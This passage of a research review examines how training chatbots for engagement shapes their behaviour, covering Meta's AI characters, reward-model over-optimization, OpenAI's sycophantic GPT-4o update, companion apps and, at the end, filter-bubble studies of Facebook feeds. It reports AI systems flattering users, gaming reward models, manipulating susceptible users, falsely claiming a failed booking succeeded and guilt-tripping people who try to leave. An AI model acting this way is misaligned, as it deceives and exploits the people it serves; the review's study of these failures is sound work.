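| 15 | +0.4%† | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Six versions rose on both metrics, four of them (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) by a clearly measurable amount. This is still a strong record, but a one-week test cannot distinguish a lasting gain from curiosity about a new model.

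The characters got worse at mathematics and programming. Compared with the Llama model that the team started from, version 7 dropped from 68.0% to 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 86.0% to 66.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The MATH score fell early and then partly recovered, from 35.4% for version 2 to 58.7% for version 14, but the MBPP score had fallen further by version 14, to 55.8%. This may be a reasonable trade for characters, since few people ask them to write code, but it would be a bad one for an agent like Muse.

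None of these figures measures whether the characters were good for the people who used them. Nie and colleagues name well-being among the product's purposes, cite research on chatbots' emotional effects, and track safety, refusals and preachy tone. But they report no survey of user satisfaction and no measure of loneliness, dependence or regret. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric had faults, but it at least began with a survey about what people found meaningful.

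### Version 12

Version 12, the over-optimized model, had the best reward-model result on user traffic but the worst result with users. On internal traffic from testers, its reward-model win rate against the previous version was only 43.7%. The 95% confidence interval for its change in depth was −5.6% to −0.2%.

According to Nie and colleagues, training had pushed the chat model towards responses unlike those the annotators had compared, and the reward model's scores for such responses were unreliable. A second, pairwise reward model did not help much, since it also favoured version 12, with a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic.

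Afterwards the team set a ceiling of 65% on the reward-model win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a wide gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. The gap looks like the better indicator, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user traffic and did very well. Their gaps were 3 and 11 points, compared with 27 for version 12. The report describes versions 13 to 15 as keeping to the ceiling, even though version 14 exceeded it on user traffic. Still, one failure is very little evidence for choosing any threshold.

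This kind of training can go wrong if the reward model misjudges what engages people, or if engagement is a bad guide to what benefits them. The A/B test caught version 12 because it had the first problem. A model that kept people chatting against their better judgement, as the bowl of crisps in Kleinberg and colleagues' example keeps people eating, would have passed the test with a high score. The report doesn't suggest that version 13 or 14 was such a model, but its evidence couldn't rule that out.

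### Why reactions mislead a reward model

Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, although real users' reactions seem to offer a way around annotators' guesses. They cite the version 12 experiment as one reason, which suggests that version 12 used such a reward, though they don't say so explicitly. They also found four biases in the signals.

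The most important problem with thumbs-up data is that people typically give a thumbs-up when a conversation is ending, which is also when the assistant thanks them and wishes them a good night. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scores flattering goodbyes highly, whether or not they contributed to the user's satisfaction.

Timing causes a related problem. If an assistant asks a clarifying question and then gives a good answer, the user usually reacts only to the answer. The question goes into the training data as a response that nobody liked, and the reward model learns to score long answers higher than short questions.

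The balance of positive and negative reactions differs by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict reactions fairly well from the activity alone. Users who are already in a good mood also react more positively, so the model gives too much weight to the tone of earlier messages and too little to the reply it is supposed to score.

All four biases arise because a user's reaction to one response depends partly on the rest of the conversation. Annotators who compare two responses to the same conversation avoid most of this bias. The mood, the activity and the stage of the conversation are the same for both responses, so they cannot explain why annotators prefer one.

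Han and colleagues show what can happen when a company uses reactions as a reward anyway. They built on the long practice of learning from clicks and likes in recommender systems, including Facebook's. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a response to leave a heart, and they do so for about one response in a thousand. Hearts looked like a good choice because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. The model predicted well at first. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of which Meta had trained to earn hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests.

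The researchers trained three models that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each model answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
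| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Per 100,000 responses, the model with the largest weight on hearts received about 28 more hearts and produced about 2,080 more responses containing "bye". In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. When one user typed gibberish, this model said goodbye turn after turn. The two models trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

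Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 16%, but such scores have no natural zero, so the percentage means little. If the 0.25-point gap holds across prompts, annotators would prefer the original model's response about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not drastic difference. The reward model for hearts also distinguished poorly between true and false answers, and it gave low scores to justified refusals because people seldom send hearts to a chatbot that has just refused them.

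This failure differs from version 12's. The reward model correctly predicted that users would leave more hearts, but more hearts did not mean better answers. Facebook had the same problem with its emoji reactions, so this failure has occurred in both feeds and an assistant, and the controlled comparison makes the cause unusually clear. The model with the smaller weight showed no repetitive goodbyes and lost little helpfulness, so the damage depends on how much weight a company gives hearts.

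Different engagement signals distort an assistant's behavior in different directions. Rewarding hearts made Meta AI end conversations too early, while rewarding another message from the user would encourage it to prolong them.

Engineers who build recommenders have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about user feedback. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender trained with reinforcement learning, treats real feedback as the protection against reward hacking, in which training exploits a reward model's errors. In its A/B tests, learning directly from users' behaviour raised time in the app by 0.30%, against 0.27% with a reward model. Both findings can be true, because the recommender learned from what users did with the videos it showed them, while Meta's teams trained the chatbot against models that predicted users' reactions. A recommender also picks from existing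 videos, whereas a chatbot can add "bye" to any reply. OneRec's engineers measured success by viewing and time in the app, so their test could not have shown that people were watching more than they wanted to.

Removing a bias from the reward does not always remove it from the assistant. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Language models imitate the style of the conversation so far, and the training prompts contained emojis. The team now cleans the prompts as well.

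### ChatGPT's flattering update

The best-known case of user feedback distorting an assistant happened outside social apps. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the system prompt, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring an earlier model, which took about a day.

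The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. When rewards are added together, a new one can lead training to favour responses that the old one alone would have discouraged. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

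OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its post-mortem includes no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour, said that the company had not built in enough nuance when using feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that internal teams blamed the excessive weight given to conversations that users had liked. The thumbs data was probably an important cause, and Meta's experiment with hearts makes that more plausible, but OpenAI has not published enough to show how much of the change the data explains.

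The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests and in A/B tests, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it decided to trust users' positive response over the testers' doubts.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees also said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to this version daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team.

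In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, rejected the theory that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. He attributed the episode to over-optimization of a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made worse by missing tests, and wrote that the people who train model behaviour at the leading labs were not thinking about retention. That is compatible with the Times's reporting, because trainers can ignore retention while product managers choose among their models partly by how often users return. Choosing among a handful of candidates affects a model much less than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, but it happens again with every update and can shape the model's behaviour without anyone intending it.

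After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the version OpenAI restored. GPT-5, which followed in August, was less validating. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

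OpenAI still wanted to train on user signals. In December 2025 Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that the signals for GPT-4o were users' choices between two responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

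Such comparisons avoid the four biases that Meta found, since both responses follow the same conversation, but another bias remains because the person choosing is the one being flattered. Lambert quotes reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. An annotator has less reason to enjoy compliments in a stranger's conversation. Meta's annotators judged other people's conversations when they worked from logs, but in the interactive sessions they judged replies to themselves.

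### Longer chats and return visits

Chai, a smaller company whose app lets people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, had tried training for engagement earlier. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The chatbot, which was not retrained, wrote four responses to each message, and a reward model picked the one to show. The study compared three such reward models with a chatbot that had none, giving each to a separate group of new users for thirty days.

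| The reward model predicts that the user will | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The target that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 points, so this difference is probably real, but it is less certain that the combined target outperformed the second target. Asking for a different response is close to an explicit complaint, while users may continue a conversation for many reasons, including that the chatbot has not yet answered their question.

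Retention is a better target than length if people leave products that waste their time. But it is still an engagement proxy, and people also return to things they wish they could give up. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI adjusts the system prompt of Ash, its mental health chatbot, through repeated A/B tests with next-day retention as the main metric. Clinicians review the candidate prompts, and any that do worse on offline tests of safety or sycophancy are rejected, however well they retain users. Those tests act as guardrail metrics, which OpenAI did not have for sycophancy in April 2025.

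Slingshot justifies the metric on the grounds that Ash users who engage more also improve more on PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. This is more justification than Meta offers for its characters. But people may use the app more because they are getting better, and a correlation that exists before a metric is optimized can weaken afterward. Hearts also correlated with higher retention before Han and colleagues trained a model to get more of them.

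### Telling the assistant what to do

Feed users rarely change their settings, so they express most of their wishes through behaviour. Someone talking to an assistant can ask it to be brief or to stop complimenting them, and a model that follows instructions will comply in its next reply.

Meta's characters got better at following instructions while they became more engaging. In interactive tests, the share of responses that went against the character's description fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, such as length limits, the score rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7.

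Both results need qualification. The original Llama model scored 87.5% on IFEval, so the rise mostly recovered what early training had lost. Nearly all of the fall in violations came before the public launch, and on a broader set of prompts they fell less, from about 27% to 16% by version 15. The most relevant evidence is that IFEval rose from 81.1% to 86.7% between versions 8 and 14, the period with the largest gains in engagement. There was no sign of a trade-off, but the improvement was not simply a by-product of engagement, because the team had trained for it using violations that annotators had labelled and bad responses they had rewritten.

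The instructions in these tests also came mostly from the character's designer. A user who didn't design the character may want something different, and the character can follow its description perfectly while ignoring what that user wants.

Assistants could also be trained on what users write in reply. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* proposes two ways to do this. In one, a model rewrites an unsatisfactory response based on the user's next message. In the other, a reward model scores responses using the user's long-term history. A reply saying that an answer was too long identifies the fault, which a thumbs-down does not. Replies can still carry the same bias as reactions, because some users object when an assistant disagrees with them, and a model trained to satisfy every complaint would learn to stop disagreeing.

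## Flattery, dependence and manipulation

A model can win approval by giving better answers or by influencing the person who judges them. A feed has limited ability to influence that person because it has to choose among existing posts. An assistant writes its answers for one person, who has often told it a lot about themselves.

### Training on ratings from users who can be swayed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated what happens when a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, generated new conversations with the updated chatbot,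 and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

They chose four settings in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | Why a harmful reply earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | The user can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, stall or cast doubt on the trip |
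| Advice on a risky act | A user who tries it has a good experience at first and rates later replies higher | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none of it in most settings.

Not everyone would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers then divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Most had backgrounds that suggested independence and gave good ratings to sound advice. A minority seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else appropriately. It didn't need to be told that these users were gullible, because other differences in their backgrounds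 were enough to tell them apart.

A small minority of users is enough to make training favour a chatbot that adapts to each user. Suppose that 98% of users approve only of careful replies and 2% only of encouraging ones. A chatbot that is careful with everyone pleases 98% of users, while one that adapts can please all of them if the conversations give enough clues about each user.

A company could easily miss this. An A/B test would show a slight rise in average approval. Williams and colleagues found that the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. When a similar model reasoned in writing before it replied, it almost always used that reasoning to justify the harmful advice as good for the user.

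The remedies they tried helped only partly. Mixing in standard safety data improved scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when this data made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the problem. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

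The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The conversations were only one or two turns long, and the largest model in the follow-up tests had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human judgements taught models to mislead the judges about factual and coding questions. That study was about wrong answers that sounded right, not about whether models target susceptible users.

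Targeted manipulation is therefore a predicted failure for assistants in social apps. It requires a reward based on users' own reactions, as in Meta's experiment with hearts. It also requires clues about who is susceptible, which the conversation can supply. The risk is lower for Meta's characters because their main reward came from annotators, and a model usually can't tell which annotator will judge a reply.

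Personalized feeds can also concentrate harm on a few people, by showing disturbing posts mainly to those who keep looking at them. But investigators can find a harmful post and the platform can count its views, whereas a manipulative reply may exist in only one private conversation.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Sycophancy is a milder way to win approval, and researchers have tested its effects on people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is. They gave 11 models, including open models from Meta, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

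The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read one reply, which either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot in that experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on a seven-point scale.

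| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed a conflict of their own. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply affected these judgements. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effects.

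Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions. That last result reflects what people said after a single session, not actual visits. The comparison was also between approval and disapproval, with no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite.

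Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without AI, and got a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone or after talking to a chatbot, which was either ordinary or instructed to be more sycophantic.

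The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The chatbot probably brought people closer because even slanted advice contains useful facts and some counterarguments, and because people who expect flattery discount it. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this benefit, but people still ended up no further apart than without AI.

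In both studies, people stayed closer to their starting positions when the chatbot was more sycophantic. But a chatbot discussing investment returns can supply facts the user hadn't considered, while in a quarrel it has only the user's version of events, and the user's self-image is also at stake. The reassuring result from the investment study may therefore not extend to personal advice, which is probably a common topic in a social app.

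The studies' results also seem to conflict on whether users want flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic model, but those in Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people like a moderate amount of flattery. A company that optimizes for approval would then settle near that amount rather than keep increasing it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. But the amount users like best can still be enough to make them less willing to apologize.

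Sycophancy, like clickbait, wins immediate approval that overstates its value. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline is usually disappointed within seconds, but a flattered user may never notice the flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". YouTube added satisfaction surveys to correct for misleading measures of behaviour, but these participants would have rated the sycophantic replies higher in such a survey.

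### Where sycophancy enters training

Cheng and colleagues suspect that optimizing for user satisfaction has already made models more sycophantic. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the usual explanation that reward models learn to favour sycophancy from people's preference for agreeable answers.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models' developers had released a copy after each main stage of training, so the researchers could measure sycophancy before and after training on preferences. Three tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, agrees with an opinion the user has stated, and protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the average scores across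 the three models, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

| Test | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protecting self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test for one model, came from a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

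Yang and colleagues also looked for a source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each dataset activates it. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most came from the fine-tuning stage, which also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. But the preference data leaned towards sycophancy too, because the preferred responses activated the pattern more than the rejected ones did.

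This is good evidence against the idea that sycophancy begins with preference training, but weaker evidence about user feedback. The three models learned from fixed public datasets, not from the reactions of a live product's users. Models that companies had already trained on preferences also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the small models could have inherited their sycophancy from them, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

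People's preferences can also shape a model through its fine-tuning examples, though the name of the training stage doesn't show this. Meta, for instance, chose its characters' fine-tuning examples partly by how engaging annotators and users were likely to find them. In a test like Yang and colleagues', any resulting sycophancy would count as an effect of fine-tuning, even though people's preferences had caused it.

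Both sides can be right, because a model can start out sycophantic from the text and examples it learned from, and user feedback can then make it more so. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the chatbot became more sycophantic on political questions while learning from ratings, and OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o is probably a real case of this. Rewards can also reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward that didn't depend on anyone's approval, and the share of answers their model changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%.

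Facebook improved its feed by setting the weight of the angry reaction to zero. A company that removes user ratings from an assistant's reward may not see as much improvement, because the assistant will probably keep whatever sycophancy it learned earlier. The company also needs to choose training examples carefully and test for sycophancy after every stage of training.

### Goodbyes and unprompted messages

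Companies reward more than approval. Some also want longer conversations, and the effects can show when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined conversation logs from three chatbots and found that people said goodbye in about 12 to 23% of conversations. The share exceeded half in the longest conversations, so goodbyes come especially from the most engaged users.

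The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai. In 1,200 conversations, a language model played the user, chatted briefly and said goodbye. The apps answered 37% of the goodbyes with an emotional appeal. Some appeals made the user feel guilty for leaving, as in "I exist solely for you", and others hinted at something the user would miss. Some characters described physically holding the user back.

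In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such appeals increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was probably low, since most people write little after saying goodbye. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. An angry reply to a chatbot's appeal counts as engagement, just as an angry comment did in Facebook's formula for ranking its feed. The appeals also made participants feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. A company that tracked only conversation length would therefore count the appeals as a success, even though they might reduce retention over several months.

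Emotional appeals at goodbye are an observed failure in companion apps, but the audit doesn't establish their cause. An app's designers might have asked for them in its instructions, the model might have imitated clingy characters in fiction, or training for engagement might have favoured them. The last explanation is plausible for Chai, which had earlier selected replies by how likely users were to continue the conversation. The audit didn't include Meta's characters, but they would be expected to make similar appeals, because the same signal helped determine their fine-tuning examples.

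A feed can load more posts only while the app is open, so social apps send notifications to bring people back. Meta has worked on a conversational counterpart, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. In a project called Omni, characters made with Meta's AI Studio message users unprompted. They can refer to earlier conversations, and in one sample message a character asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks.

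Under the project's rules, a character may write only to someone who has sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It may send only one follow-up and must stop if the user doesn't answer. It should avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user has raised them. Contractors check sample messages for relevance and friendliness. Meta declined to tell Business Insider which of the features were already public.

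Many feed notifications report something another person did, such as commenting on a photo, so their number depends partly on other people's activity. A character can write without anyone else doing anything, and it can make each message personal. A question from a familiar character may also be harder to ignore than a count of new likes, because leaving a question unanswered feels rude. The limit of one follow-up matters because without it the company could send such messages every day.

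These messages would also score well on breadth, Meta's measure of how often people engage. A user who answers a character's question with one word counts as engaged that day, just like someone who starts a long conversation. If Meta judged the feature by breadth, it could mistake politeness for interest. The conditions for this mistake exist, but no published test shows whether it has happened.

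### What happens over weeks

Single sessions can't show whether people become dependent. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomized trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The chatbot was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the model Meta's characters also started from. The researchers adjusted its warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. The five resulting versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to befriend the user.

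At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warmer versions and grew to like the colder ones. A one-week A/B test, like those Meta ran on its characters, would have covered mainly the early part of this period and overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth.

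People who used the warmer versions were more attached to them. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future, but the warmth did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

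Wanting something more while liking it less is a sign of compulsive use. Kleinberg and colleagues model a similar case, a scroller who keeps going without getting anything out of it. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern of wanting more and liking less in 23% of participants, but that figure covers all versions of the chatbot, including the cold ones. Warmth added about 4 percentage points, or one case in every 23 people. The combination of a warm version and conversations about personal matters added one case in every 11. The pattern was not a clinical diagnosis. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

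Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little below that peak, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. A company that adjusted its assistant's warmth to maximize engagement would therefore also come close to maximizing attachment, without anyone choosing dependence as a goal.

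Other studies of companion chatbots have mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. An earlier study of ChatGPT linked longer use with more loneliness and dependence, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that it had no comparison group without the chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and they were not randomly assigned to use the app, so unhappiness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

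Researchers have also studied existing users by taking the assistant away, as they had already done with social media. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and those participants also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended. Time spent working did not change measurably.

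The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. This could have distorted the comparison, although the results held up when the researchers adjusted for it. The findings also only partly match those of studies in which people gave up social media. Those studies had found more offline socializing and greater well-being, but Zhao and colleagues found no change in mood or general well-being.

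Some participants said that when they went without ChatGPT, they asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. An assistant can therefore replace contact with other people by being useful, even if its maker never trained it to flatter or to prolong conversations. Removing engagement from the reward would not prevent that. An assistant in a messaging app could suggest asking a friend, who may be reachable in the same app.

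## Filter bubbles and personalization

The filter-bubble hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that personalization narrows what people see, because a ranking system learns what they like and shows them more of it. The second is that seeing mostly one side makes their beliefs more extreme or makes them dislike the other side more. Both claims have to hold for personalization to polarize people in this way. Researchers have tested both on real feeds, and the results for each are weaker than the popular version of the hypothesis suggests.

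### What ranking adds to people's own choices

Facebook users mostly see posts from sources that share their politics. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analysed what active adult users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020, using a Facebook classifier to estimate political leanings. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups on their own side and 14.7% from the opposite side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from their own side. Political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

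These figures don't show what ranking contributed, because people befriend and follow others who resemble them. To measure its contribution, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave randomly chosen users a reverse-chronological feed. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the ordinary ranked feed on Facebook and 48.1% of the chronological one, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, so ranking added 5.6 percentage points. Ranking also slightly increased the share from the opposite side, from 18.7% to 20.7%, and reduced the share from sources in the middle.

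For political posts, ranking may even have weakened the filter bubble. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a researcher's blog post, cites a result in the supplement to Guess and colleagues' paper: ranking reduced exposure to political content from like-minded sources compared with chronological order. Another paper from the same project seems to conflict with this. It tracked political news links among 208 million users and found, in Iyer's summary, that liberal and conservative audiences were more separate in what they saw than in what they could have seen, and still more separate in what they clicked on or shared. The findings can both be right, since the first concerns the politics of whoever posted and the second concerns the audience of each link. The separation was much stronger for pages and groups, which people choose largely by their politics, than for friends.

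### Three changed feeds during the 2020 election

The chronological feed test was one of several experiments that academics ran with Meta from late September to late December 2020. Meta paid for the project and Meta researchers took part, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

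The table shows what each change did to Facebook feeds. The sample sizes for the first two rows come from Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

| Change | Participants | Share from like-minded sources (53.7% in the ordinary feed) | Other changes in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 48.1% | Over two thirds more untrustworthy content, almost half as much uncivil content |
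| No reshared posts | About 23,000 | 51.1% | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 23,377 | 36.2% | Less uncivil content, slightly more from the opposite side |

None of the three feed changes measurably affected polarization. People in the chronological group used the platforms much less, but their views on issues and feelings about the other party did not measurably change. Participants whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) treats this result as clear within the sample but less certain for users in general. Andrew Guess, the lead author, explained to Princeton SPIA that more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

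The experiment that demoted like-minded sources is the most direct test of whether narrow exposure shifts beliefs, because it cut exposure to those sources by a third and was designed to change nothing else. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight preregistered outcomes, including ideological extremity, dislike of the other party and belief in false claims, and ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile, so any effect they missed was small.

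Several things might explain why so large a change in the feed did so little. Most of the posts that replaced like-minded ones came from neutral sources, so participants didn't hear much more of the other side's case. They also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw. The experiment lasted only three months, and views on a presidential race are hard to change in the final weeks. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that even removing political ads from the feeds of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the same election made no detectable difference.

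### The emergency measures

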